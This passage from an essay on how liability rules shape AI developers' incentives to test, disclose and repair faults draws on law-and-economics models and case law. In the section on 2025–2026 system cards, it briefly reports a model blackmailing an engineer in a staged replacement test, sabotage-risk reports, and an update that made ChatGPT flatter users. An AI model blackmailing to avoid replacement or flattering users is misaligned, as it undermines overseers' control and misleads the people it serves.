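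- **Unconditional negligence:** the court expects the care that suits the true risk, even if discovering that risk would have cost more than it was worth.
- **Actual-information negligence:** the court expects only the care that suits what the developer really knew.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't test | Developer's cost if it tests and repairs when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 4.4 |
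| Complete negligence | 10 | 4.4 |
| Conditional negligence | 10 | 4.4 |
| Unconditional negligence | 10 | 4.4 |
| Actual-information negligence | 0 | 4.4 |

A developer gains by not testing only under actual-information negligence, which judges its care by what it actually knew. Repairing without testing would cost 12 and avoid only 10 of expected harm, so a developer that has not tested acts reasonably by not repairing. It therefore owes no damages, and the people it injures bear the expected harm of 10. If it tests, it pays for the test and perhaps for the repair too.

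Even this rule encourages testing when a developer that hasn't tested would have to make repairs it may not need. If the repair cost only 8, such a developer would have to make it every time, because 8 is less than 10. Testing would let it skip the repair four times out of five, and its expected cost would fall from 8 to 3.6.

Negligence can also encourage too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Kaplow and Shavell, also from 1992, that a company may overspend on information because meeting the standard frees it from paying for the harm that remains. Suppose the test costs 7, and a repaired fault still causes 10 of harm on average. Testing then costs society 7 + 20% × (12 + 10) = 11.4, which is more than the 10 it costs not to test. But under unconditional negligence, a developer that tests pays only 7 + 20% × 12 = 9.4, so it runs a test that isn't worth its cost. Conditional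 negligence avoids this problem, but it requires the court to judge whether the test was worthwhile based on what was known before the result.

Ordinary negligence law is closest to the conditional version, because a victim can win by showing that a reasonable developer would have found the fault. A defect rule with imputed knowledge is closer to the unconditional version. But a negligence case can be closer to the actual-information version if the victim can prove what the developer knew but not what it should have looked for. Let s be the chance that a victim can show that a reasonable developer would have run the test. A developer that skips the test expects to pay 10s, so it tests only if s is above 0.44.

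This is the best argument for moving from fault to defect, since outsiders will often struggle to show which tests a reasonable AI developer would have run. The argument is weaker if negligence law makes carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves egregiously, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself, courts should let the jury infer carelessness or make the developer prove that it was careful. In those cases s would be close to 1 for a developer that never tested, but one that tested thoroughly could still defend itself. The proposal would help less with subtle faults, such as a drug check that fails on one misspelling.

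Making proof easier could mean that lawsuits bring less information to light. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that negligence cases reveal more because victims' lawyers have to investigate how the company managed its risks. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that such lawyers had a direct role in starting car recalls. Ramakrishnan expects lawyers to investigate even when they don't have to prove fault, since evidence of bad conduct can increase an award. The family of Adam Raine, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan's expectation seems plausible for deaths and other large claims, but lawyers with a modest claim and no need to prove fault would probably stop investigating earlier.

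### How insurance can make ignorance attractive

Bajtelsmit and Thistle extend Shavell's comparison to companies that dislike risk and can buy insurance. Suppose the repair costs 35 instead of 12. Testing is still worthwhile on average, with an expected cost of 2 + 20% × 35 = 9. But a company that doesn't test can buy full insurance for a premium of 10 and know exactly what it will pay. If it tests, it pays 2 if the model is sound and 37 if it isn't. A small company might reasonably prefer the certain 10, even under strict liability.

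Insurance can remove the financial risk of testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy in which everyone pays the same premium and the insurer refunds the extra cost of care to a policyholder that discovers a high risk. In this example, the company would pay a premium of 7 and 2 for the test, and the insurer would cover the repair. The company would test because it would pay 9 whatever the result. This matters mostly for smaller companies that build products on other developers' models, since fear of a $35 million repair is unlikely to stop a company the size of OpenAI from testing.

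### When victims can't prove what harmed them

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove that the model caused their harm. Let q be the chance that they can. A developer that doesn't test then expects to pay 10q, while testing and repairing still costs it 4.4, so it tests only if q is above 0.44. If victims can prove causation for one harm in four, the developer expects to pay 2.5 without testing, so testing would leave it 1.9 worse off.

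Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American law has created this problem for chemicals. A worker may develop cancer decades after exposure, and cancer has many causes. According to *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, the worker has to show that the substance can cause the disease and that it did so in this case. Without scientific studies the claim fails, and usually only the manufacturer can carry them out. It knows the chemical's composition, which the law often protects as a trade secret. As of 1987, the government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances, and each study took about six to eight years.

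Some of the missing knowledge cannot practically be obtained. Researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Wagner separates questions like this from those that a manufacturer could answer with a reasonable amount of testing, and objects that courts leave victims to bear the consequences when either kind goes unanswered.

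Wagner therefore disputes Shavell's favourable result for strict liability, which rests on the assumption that victims have another source of evidence. In the example, this means assuming q is 1. Wagner accepts that causation is easier to prove when an injury follows immediately, or when a disease is so rare that it points to one substance as the cause.

Finding a fault can cost a company even more if it has already sold the product. Suppose the fault, if it exists, has already caused 50 of harm and will cause another 50 unless the company repairs it. Suppose also that a positive test would let every past victim prove causation. Under strict liability, not testing costs the company 20q, and testing costs 2 + 20% × (12 + 50) = 14.4. The company will now test only if q is above 0.72, although the test is worth just as much to society as before.

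A defence for companies that tested as thoroughly as science allowed ought to help, but Wagner considers it unreliable. Some states don't recognise it, and victims can often choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short, in which case the company loses the defence and its test results become evidence against it.

The evidence on chemicals fits this account. Wagner reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found enough information for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Regulators required tests for pesticides and drugs, which suggests that liability alone produced little research. But companies may have skipped tests for reasons other than fear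 of lawsuits, since testing costs money, many of these chemicals may have seemed harmless, and managers could expect to have changed jobs before any cancers appeared.

Wagner proposed relieving victims of much of the burden of proving causation, as did the law professor Margaret Berger in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). A court could, for example, presume that an untested chemical caused the victim's disease unless the manufacturer showed otherwise. This would raise q to nearly 1 for companies that hadn't tested, and give them a strong reason to do so. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the traditional requirement. Under a presumption, companies could end up paying for diseases their products didn't cause, especially when no affordable test could clear a safe product. The case for the presumption is strongest where a cheap test would have settled the question.

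Companies can also influence the research that others rely on. Wagner (2023), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling what scientists know about their products. A duty to test would not prevent this if the company could choose the tests and which results to publish.

### Open weights and logged access

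Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would give a developer less reason to avoid studying its model's dangers, but more reason to make harm difficult to trace. Under negligence, a study that uncovers a danger may help a victim show that the developer should have done more. The victim doesn't need that evidence under strict liability, but the developer has to pay for any harm that victims can trace to its model, however careful it was.

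Ramakrishnan compares open weights with logged access. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. With logged access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and the developer records users' questions and the model's responses.

Suppose an expected harm of 4 (again, an invented figure) remains after every reasonable precaution. Victims can trace 90% of it if the developer keeps logs and 10% if it publishes the weights. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay 3.6 if it keeps logs and 0.4 if it publishes the weights. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing in either case, and the logs may help it prove that it monitored users for dangerous behaviour.

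The argument works for a developer that expects a court to find it careful. A careless developer gains from the absence of logs under either rule, because a victim who can't prove causation loses a negligence claim too. Negligence has another advantage here, because a court could find that publishing the weights was itself careless if doing so made dangerous misuse impossible to monitor.

The effect on real release decisions may be modest. A developer that publishes its weights gives up some revenue from selling access, and that loss could easily exceed a saving of 3.2. Open weights may make it harder to prove that a model caused a particular injury, but they also let independent researchers study the model, which may make it easier to prove that it can cause injuries of that kind. The incentive to avoid records is more worrying when a company keeps its model private and logs less, because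 outsiders then get neither the records nor the weights.

### Hindsight and faults that no one could have found

Courts sometimes judge a design using information that emerged only after people had used the product, as in the asbestos cases. Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* examines how this practice affects manufacturers' incentives. In the testing example, a jury using hindsight knows that the fault existed and that a repair costing 12 would have prevented 50 of harm. A developer that didn't test is therefore liable whenever the fault causes harm and victims can prove causation. It expects to pay 10, so it prefers to test.

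If no existing test could have found the fault, the developer still expects to pay 10. Testing can't reduce that cost, so the developer has to charge more, hold the model back or try to invent a better test. If inventing one cost 3, and running it and making any necessary repair cost 4.4, the total would be 7.4, which is less than 10, so the research would be worthwhile for both the developer and society.

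A development-risk defence removes this reason to do the research. A developer that doesn't invent the test can prove that science didn't allow anyone to discover the fault, and so pays nothing. If it invents the test, it spends 7.4 and loses the defence for that kind of fault in future. Its competitors may also lose the defence once the method becomes known.

The defence still encourages developers to search thoroughly with known methods, because a developer that skipped those methods can't rely on it. But it gives developers little reason to invent new ones. Abolishing the defence could discourage useful new products, as the California court feared in *Anderson*. The EU's version will matter for AI partly because methods of testing advanced models are still developing.

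A court that uses hindsight can also excuse a company that made a bad decision. *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* considers products that look reasonable at trial but should have looked unreasonable when the company distributed them. Suppose a safeguard costs 12. Without it, there is a 20% chance that a model will cause 50 of harm and an 80% chance that it will cause only 5, and no test can tell which. Expected harm is 14, so the developer should install the safeguard. But if the harm turns out to be 5, a court using hindsight will decide that the safeguard wasn't worth its cost and won't hold the developer liable. The developer leaves the safeguard out because it expects to pay only 10 in damages, which is 20% of 50.

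*Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* argues for liability in such cases and, in some circumstances, for a rule that makes a company pay if its behaviour was wrong either at the time or in hindsight. The developer would then expect to pay 14 and would install the safeguard. The article found no reported case in which a victim had sued on this basis, so courts would have almost no precedent to follow.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

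Like chemical manufacturers, frontier AI developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. They control the training process, their unreleased models, and often the records of how people use the released ones. Ramakrishnan notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks of their own systems. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks, and therefore proposes regulation that lets the government or independent experts make sure they investigate properly.

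Causation will often be easier to prove for harm from a chatbot's advice than for harm from a toxic chemical. The person harmed may have the conversation saved, and an outsider can put the same question to a public model within minutes instead of waiting six years for an animal study. The conversation may not prove causation, especially after a suicide, but it is far better evidence than a cancer victim usually has. q could therefore be high enough in these cases for a defect rule to encourage testing.

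It will probably be much lower when a criminal uses a model to plan an attack and leaves no record, or when a medical assistant makes doctors slightly more likely to miss a rare disease. Doctors would miss some cases without the assistant too, so it would be hard to prove that the assistant caused a particular missed diagnosis. Moving from fault-based to defect-based liability wouldn't solve this, because victims have to prove causation under both rules.

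The tests are also less reliable than in the simple example. Suppose the test costing 2 finds the fault only half the time. It is still worth running, because society's cost is 2 + 10% × 12 + 10% × 50 = 8.2, compared with 10 without the test. Under strict liability, however, the developer also pays for the faults the test misses. Testing costs the developer 3.2 + 5q and not testing costs it 10q, so it tests only if q is above 0.64.

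Under negligence with a duty to test, a developer that tested properly owes nothing for the faults it missed. It pays 3.2 if it tests and expects to pay 10 × q × s if it doesn't, where q is the test's reliability and s is the chance that a victim can show which test was missing. When q is 0.6, strict liability doesn't give the developer enough reason to test, but negligence does if s is above about 0.53. Negligence therefore works better when tests are unreliable, provided that victims can usually show which test was missing. If they usually can't, a defect rule works better, but only when q is high.

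Developers also test for reasons unrelated to liability. Finding wrong answers or broken code helps a developer improve its product, whereas a chemical company rarely earns more by discovering that its product causes cancer. This commercial benefit is probably smallest for rare disasters, which few customers will encounter. Those disasters may also cost more than the developer can pay. In the original example, a developer with assets below 22 would skip the test even under strict liability with perfect proof of causation, because 20% of its assets would be less than the test's cost of 4.4.

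## Telling users about known risks and fixing faults after release

Once a developer has tested its model, it may know about a danger that its customers don't. A doctor who knew that an AI medical assistant sometimes confuses two drugs could check its answers or stop using it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines whether the law should force companies to publish what they find. A duty to publish helps customers if the company has test results, but it makes testing less attractive because the company can no longer withhold bad ones.

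### Why companies learn more when they can stay silent

In the model, each company starts out not knowing the expected harm, h, of its product. It can pay to learn h, and it can choose to prove the result to customers. A customer buys if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm she expects to bear. The model first assumes that nobody can sue.

If disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent company hasn't tested, so they expect the average harm, E(h). If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Customers realise this, so they expect more than the average harm from a silent company. But they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked. Their estimate is

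E(h | silent) = a × E(h) + (1 − a) × (average harm among companies hiding a result)

where a is the share of silent companies that haven't tested. A company publishes its result only if h is below this estimate.

If every company knew its own risk, all but the riskiest would eventually disclose it. The safest silent company would publish to avoid being mistaken for a riskier one, then the next safest would do the same, and so on. Companies that haven't tested prevent this, because users can't tell them from companies that are withholding bad results.

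Unreliable tests also help companies hide bad results. In Golding (1982), *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a company with a bad result can claim that its test was inconclusive. If customers don't mind risk, Golding's equation implies that companies hide the worst 9% of their results when one test in a hundred is inconclusive, and the worst third when one in four is. An AI model's test results can change with small changes in the wording of the questions, so a developer can often find a reason to doubt a bad result.

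Companies have more reason to test their products when they can keep the results private. They lose fewer sales after a bad result because they can withhold it, while companies that don't test lose sales because customers suspect them of hiding a bad result. More companies therefore test, and the public learns about more good results.

Whether this is better overall depends on the product, as two of Polinsky and Shavell's examples show. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, the harm is either 4 or 6, and production is free. Finding out the harm costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the other half.

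| | 80% chance that the harm is 4 | 25% chance that the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of testing to the company if it must publish | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of testing to the company if it can stay silent | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests if publication is mandatory | Companies with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Who tests if publication is voluntary | Companies with cheap tests | Companies with cheap tests |
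| Social welfare, mandatory | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same companies test under either rule, and the only effect of silence is that some customers buy a product that is worth 5 to them and does them 6 of harm. In the second, a duty to publish stops all testing. With voluntary disclosure, some companies test, find that their product is fairly safe, and can sell it to customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

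The gain from silence in the second example is small, and Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that separates the two cases. They also note that a government that can order the right tests should require companies to publish the results. The case for silence therefore depends on regulators not knowing which tests to order, which is largely true for advanced AI.

### How liability changes the value of silence

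Polinsky and Shavell find the same pattern under negligence. Companies take the required care and pay no damages, so customers bear the remaining harm. Customers still want to know how large that harm is, so bad news reduces sales. The negligence rule they study covers only carelessness in making the product. A company that could also be liable for failing to warn would gain less by staying silent.

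Under strict liability with full compensation, customers don't need to know the risk because the company will pay for any harm. Disclosing a high risk therefore doesn't reduce sales, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The company still gains from testing, because it can set a better price if it knows how much it will have to pay in damages. Riskier products then cost more, so customers respond to the risk even if they don't know about it.

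Moving from fault-based to defect-based liability has this effect only if it makes the developer pay for residual harm. Under the Restatement's design rule, customers still bear most of that harm, so the developer's reason to stay silent largely remains.

The result for strict liability also depends on three assumptions that often fail.

The first is full compensation. If customers expect to recover only 70% of their losses, they still bear an expected loss of 1.8 from a product with expected harm of 6, compared with 1.2 from one with expected harm of 4. The company therefore still gains from staying silent about the risk, though less than it would under negligence. For deaths and serious injuries, money may be a poor substitute for safety, however much the court awards.

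Publishing a test result can give past victims the proof of causation they lacked. A careful company can therefore gain more from staying silent under strict liability than under negligence.

The model also ignores reputation. A bad result for one AI model may reduce sales of the developer's other products, even if the law fully compensates everyone harmed. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) reports a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman in which drug and car makers lost far more in stock-market value after recalls than the recalls directly cost. Other researchers have criticised the study. Reputation can also give companies a reason to admit defects. In a 1991 model by Welling, which Spier also describes, companies that do so earn customers' trust and sell more later.

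A company also has a reason to disclose risks that customers can reduce themselves. If a doctor can avoid most of the harm by checking one kind of answer, a strictly liable developer wants her to know which kind. Polinsky and Shavell find that a strictly liable company will reveal even bad news, provided that customers who ignore reasonable precautions lose their right to compensation. This version of their argument seems the most useful one for AI assistants, since users can often check the output.

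### Price as a substitute for disclosure

Customers may also infer safety from the price. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer damages payments. Suppose the safer version costs 9 per unit to make and harms 10% of its users, while the riskier version costs 7 and harms 30%. If the company pays 5 for each injury, the total cost per unit is 9.5 for the safer version and 8.5 for the riskier one. If it pays 20, the totals are 11 and 13.

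When a company pays little in damages, a high price signals safety. A company with the riskier version of the product makes more on each sale, so it would lose too much by raising its price and selling fewer units. When a company pays a lot in damages, a low price can signal safety, because a company with the riskier version would owe too much in damages to profit at that price.

Whether mandatory disclosure helps also depends on the level of liability. When liability is low, a safe company may charge too much and sell too little to signal its safety, so requiring disclosure may help. When liability is high, a safe company signals its safety with a low price, which benefits customers. Publishing the safety result would let the company raise its price again, so in the model disclosure reduces welfare even when it is free.

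AI customers probably learn little from this at present. The price of an AI model depends heavily on its abilities and the computing power it uses, and many chatbots are free. Customers would struggle to work out how much of the price reflects expected damages.

### Warnings as a defence

A company often learns of a danger only after people have started using its product. Spier's model compares liability rules for this situation. Suppose the value customers place on continuing to use an AI tool is spread evenly between $2 and $12, and the developer discovers a fault that will cause each user $8 of harm on average. Everyone who values continued use at less than $8 should stop using the tool.

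Under strict liability, customers have no reason to stop using the tool, because the developer will compensate them. The developer has to pay them to give it up. Offering less than $8 saves it money on every customer who accepts, and with these figures its best offer is $5. Customers who value the tool at between $5 and $8 therefore keep using it.

The developer will also make this offer too rarely. It saves an average of $0.90 per customer, while the total gain to the developer and its customers is $1.35. If contacting each customer costs $1, the developer won't make the offer, even though the total gain would exceed the cost.

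A negligence rule can do better here. If the developer is liable only when it fails to give a warning that was worth its cost, it will send the warning. Customers then bear any harm, so everyone who values the tool at less than $8 stops using it. The gain rises to $1.80 per customer, which more than covers the $1 cost. Under a similar duty in the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the users and reach them effectively, and the danger justifies the expense. Spier reports that more than 30 American states have adopted some version of this duty since 1998.

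Spier admits that the court would need to know a great deal to apply this rule accurately, including how much customers value the product and what the company had learned.

Making the company strictly liable unless it warned would encourage it to warn even when a warning is useless. Suppose the fault causes only $1.50 of harm and every customer values the tool at $2 or more, so nobody should stop using it. The developer will still spend $1 on a warning to avoid $1.50 in damages. People may also stop reading warnings if they get too many, which Spier mentions as a general concern about mass mailings and fine print. A notice under every chatbot answer saying that it may contain mistakes costs almost nothing and doesn't tell the user which answers to check. A court that accepted such a notice as a defence would encourage developers to add more of them and give developers less reason to fix the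 mistakes.

### The chance to fix faults later

A developer that can repair a model after release may take less care beforehand. Chen and Hua (2012), in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, find that greater liability has two opposite effects on spending before sale. Liability makes customers more willing to buy, so the company sells more units and earns more from making them safe. But it also makes the company do more to fix faults after sale, which reduces the benefit of preventing them. As liability increases, spending before sale can therefore rise at first and then fall.

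Chen and Hua's 2010 working paper, *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, adds that full liability tends to be best for society when a bad product could cause very large losses, while partial liability can be better when the losses are smaller. A fall in spending before sale therefore isn't always a bad sign, since later fixes may prevent the same harm more cheaply. That reasoning works for a chatbot that gives a few bad answers before its developer corrects it, but not for a model that helps someone cause a disaster in its first week. It also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control.

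Chen and Hua also model AI products directly in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They find that holding companies liable for more than the actual harm can stop them from giving products such as self-driving cars too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. But no liability rule in their model produces a fully efficient result when the research is aimed at reducing the risk of extreme, large-scale harm.

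Users of downloadable models may refuse to install a fix, as car owners sometimes ignore recalls. In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua compares two liability rules for customers who ignore a recall. If the company remains liable to them, it may recall too few products. If they lose their claims, more customers return the product, which can also discourage the company from announcing a recall. Developers of hosted models largely avoid this problem because they can change the model for everyone at once.

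### Why a public repair can cost more than a quiet one

Past victims can also learn from a recall what may have hurt them. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that the prospect of their lawsuits leads companies to recall products too rarely and too late. Nobody had sued over the cholesterol drug Baycol before Bayer withdrew it in 2001, but within about a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

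Suppose a developer suspects that its medical assistant is causing injuries, and there is a 50% chance that the suspicion is right. If it is, future users will suffer 100 in harm from injuries of this kind. The assistant will cause 60 of that, and other things will cause the rest. The assistant's expected harm is therefore 30, while continued sales are worth 20, so the developer should withdraw the assistant if it can't be repaired.

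The table uses Ben-Shahar's assumption that a developer pays only for the injuries it actually caused if it says nothing, but for all injuries of this kind among past users if it announces a withdrawal. The table also includes repairs, which Ben-Shahar doesn't model. The added assumptions are that repairs are free and completely effective, and that announcing one has the same effect on lawsuits as announcing a withdrawal.

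| Developer's choice | Past use is a quarter of future use | Past use equals future use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep selling without a repair | −17.5 | −40 |
| Withdraw publicly | −12.5 | −50 |
| Repair publicly | 7.5 | −30 |
| Repair quietly | 12.5 | −10 |

If withdrawal is the only remedy, the developer withdraws the assistant when it discovers the problem early but keeps selling it when past use has grown. The harm to future users is the same in both cases, but announcing the problem later exposes the developer to more claims from past users.

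Ben-Shahar finds that this also weakens the incentive to investigate. A company that wouldn't act on a bad result has no reason to pay for the study that might produce it. This finding contradicts the suggestion in *Beshada*, the New Jersey asbestos case, that liability for dangers discovered later would encourage safety research. Ben-Shahar's model is more convincing about harms with many possible causes, such as heart attacks, than about a chatbot's bad advice to someone who saved the conversation, because an announcement leads to few new claims if past victims already know what hurt them.

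For a hosted AI model, the last two rows matter most. The developer can usually keep selling while it fixes the fault, so fear of claims over past use gives it little reason to delay the repair, but does give it a reason not to disclose the fault. In the example, silence is worth 5 or 20, depending on past use. A quiet repair protects future users but leaves past users uninformed. If a coding assistant has been writing insecure programs, for instance, the programs its customers are already running stay insecure after the developer fixes the assistant.

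Rapid growth in AI use weakens a developer's incentive to keep quiet about faults in a new product, because past use is small compared with future use. The incentive is stronger for a mature product with many past users. EU liability for missing safety updates pushes developers to fix faults, but doesn't by itself remove their incentive to keep quiet about why a fix was needed.

### Later repairs as evidence

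American law tries to protect companies that make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a victim can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair doesn't prove the company was at fault before, and that admitting it might discourage companies from making products safer. The victim can still use the repair for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

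Ben-Shahar thinks the rule could remove the distortion entirely if it kept the number of successful claims the same after a recall. In the second column of the table, a public withdrawal would then cost 30 instead of 50, so the developer would prefer it to continued sales at a cost of 40. But an announcement could still alert victims and their lawyers, who may find other evidence. Ben-Shahar accepts that the rule's benefit would then be only partial.

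Ben-Shahar considers other remedies, such as protecting the company from claims over products it sold before the danger emerged. Punitive damages for deliberate delay might also help, but a court would have to work out what the company knew and when.

Since 1997, Rule 407 has protected only changes made after the injury that led to the lawsuit. If an AI developer fixes a dangerous fault in March, a user whom the old version injured in January can't use the fix to prove a defect. But if a customer is still running the old version and it injures someone in April, Rule 407 doesn't exclude the fix. A developer that keeps old versions available therefore creates usable evidence against them each time it improves the new one. This gives it a reason to retire old versions quickly, which may be good for safety but inconvenient for customers who built products on them.

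The rule also doesn't define the measures it covers, so courts have interpreted it differently (McQuillan, 2023, *Limiting Limited Liability*). A content filter added after an injury looks like a safety measure, but a routine retraining that happens to remove the fault is harder to classify.

State courts don't all follow the federal approach. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was badly hurt when a vehicle fell into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gear box. The maker switched to malleable iron three years after the accident, and the jury heard about the change before awarding him $700,000. The California Supreme Court upheld the award because the state's ban on evidence of later improvements applied to negligence and not to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk countless further lawsuits by leaving a product unimproved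 just to keep the improvement from being used as evidence. It later applied the same exception to a warning issued after an accident.

In a state that follows *Ault*, moving from fault-based to defect-based liability therefore removes the protection for later repairs. Hawaii's *Rule 407 Subsequent remedial measures* (2023) similarly lets victims use later measures to prove a dangerous defect in a product. The federal rule has explicitly extended the protection to defect claims since 1997, but vLex's *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* describes the wider question as controversial.

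Justice Clark, who dissented in *Ault*, objected that companies change products for many reasons. Carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model, but a jury that hears about only one may treat it as an admission. The objection is stronger for AI, because a developer may retrain a model to make it faster or cheaper and change thousands of its answers in the process. Still, the majority's main reasoning fits hosted AI fairly well, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users has far more to fear from leaving a known fault in place than from one jury hearing about the repair.

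The majority's argument doesn't apply as well to telling people about the repair. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence excludes later safety measures as proof of a defect but allows a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to purchasers as evidence. If a Texas court treated an AI model as a product, a developer could fix a fault without creating evidence of a defect, but an email telling customers about the fault could help them prove their case. Other courts have excluded recall notices. JD Supra describes an Alabama case in which a federal court excluded a letter recalling a prosthetic hip, dated four months after the patient received hers, because she offered it only to prove a defect.

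### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

AI developers often publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release a major model. These reports include bad results, which suggests that the incentive to hide them is not overwhelming. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model invented facts on 33% of the questions in a test about people, roughly twice the rate of its earlier model o1. The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which it expected to be replaced. Anthropic also published separate reports in 2025 and 2026 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

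These unfavourable disclosures can be consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which a company publishes any result that is better than customers would assume if it stayed silent. Many people already fear that advanced AI is dangerous, so a worrying result with a careful explanation may reassure them more than silence would. Some developers also publish because transparency statutes or their own commitments require it, and because safety researchers want to work for companies that do.

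The blackmail took place in a staged test that hurt nobody, so there were no past victims who could sue once the result was published. Ben-Shahar's argument predicts that developers will stay silent about faults that have already injured users who don't know the cause, and a system card written at release will rarely describe such faults.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is closer to a recall. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI removed it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had not tested specifically for this behaviour before release, and that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off. The admission was embarrassing, but staying silent would have hidden little because users had already posted many examples of the flattery. The update had also been in use for only a few days, and Ben-Shahar's model predicts that a company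 will be most willing to act at that early stage.

Readers of a system card can't tell how many results the developer left out or how many tests it decided not to run. A developer that publishes ten bad results might have found ten or a hundred. A better check would start with the faults the developer's staff had confirmed in released models, then measure how many the company told its users about and how quickly. This would require an outsider with access to the company's internal records, or a regulator that collects and publishes fault reports. For years, the US Food and Drug Administration did so only in part for medical devices.

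## What developers write down and how courts use it

Victims who sue a developer can see some of its internal records. American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery, so a jury may see a frank email or test report. Developers know this when they decide what to put in writing.

Suppose the company that sells the AI health assistant tests it on 1,000 questions about drug combinations before release, and 14 of the answers are dangerous. The safety team writes in a report that an automatic check would have caught 12 of them but would delay the launch by three weeks. After the launch, a user follows bad advice of the same kind and suffers a bleed, and her lawyers obtain the report.

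### One report in two kinds of lawsuit

In a negligence case, the report's effect depends on what the managers did next. If they added the check, the company can use the report as evidence that it looked for dangers and acted on what it found, as OpenAI has done with its testing in the Raine case. If they launched without the check, the plaintiff can use the report as evidence that they knew of the danger and had a way to fix it.

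The report also helps the user prove causation, a harder part of her case. Ramakrishnan discusses Weil's argument that a victim who proves a developer tested too little must still prove that more testing would have prevented her injury. Usually nobody knows what the missing test would have found. Here the company ran the test, so she only has to show that the check would have caught the answer she received.

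Under a defect rule, careful testing is no defence. Her lawyers will still want the report, because it describes a safer design and what that design would cost. If she didn't save the conversation, the 14 dangerous answers also make it easier to believe that the assistant gave her one. Where the law has a development-risk defence, the report would defeat any claim that nobody could have discovered the fault. The report could also help the company if the check had blocked hundreds of safe answers as well, because it would then support an argument that the safer design's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

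The company's knowledge matters again if the user seeks punitive damages, which normally require malice or recklessness. Because evidence of bad conduct can still increase an award, Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly relieve companies' fear that their own records will be used against them.

A defect rule could make written reports less attractive to developers than they are under negligence. Suppose each claim is worth $1 million, and the developer expects four in five reports to be favourable, showing that it acted carefully, and one in five to be unfavourable, showing that managers failed to address a danger. Under negligence, a victim wins 50% of the time without a report, 20% with a favourable report and 90% with an unfavourable one. Under the defect rule, she wins 70% of the time without a report or with a favourable one, and 90% with an unfavourable one. In the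 rows with punitive damages, a victim who wins with an unfavourable report receives another $1 million on average.

| Expected cost per claim | No written reports | Written reports | Written reports that prevent one claim in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $500,000 | $340,000 | $306,000 |
| Negligence with punitive damages | $500,000 | $520,000 | $468,000 |
| Defect rule | $700,000 | $740,000 | $666,000 |
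| Defect rule with punitive damages | $700,000 | $920,000 | $828,000 |

Favourable reports save the developer money under negligence but not under the defect rule, while unfavourable ones hurt it under both. The last column includes the main benefit of written reports, which is that engineers can fix faults they would otherwise forget or never hear about. With that benefit included, the developer prefers written reports in every row except the last. The danger to record-keeping in this example comes from combining a defect rule with punitive damages, and how large it is depends on how juries react to what they read.

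### Companies that weighed costs against lives

A notorious document of this kind came from Ford. In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly injured a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later reduced to $3.5 million. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed cheap safety improvements for eight years because an internal analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed they would be unprofitable.

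The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in 1991. According to the law blog Overlawyered's summary of his correction, the memo was about American cars in general, not the Pinto or even Fords in particular. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, adds that it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford wrote it because federal regulators were considering a new safety rule. Ford estimated in the memo that a design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits, counting each burn death as a loss of $200,000.

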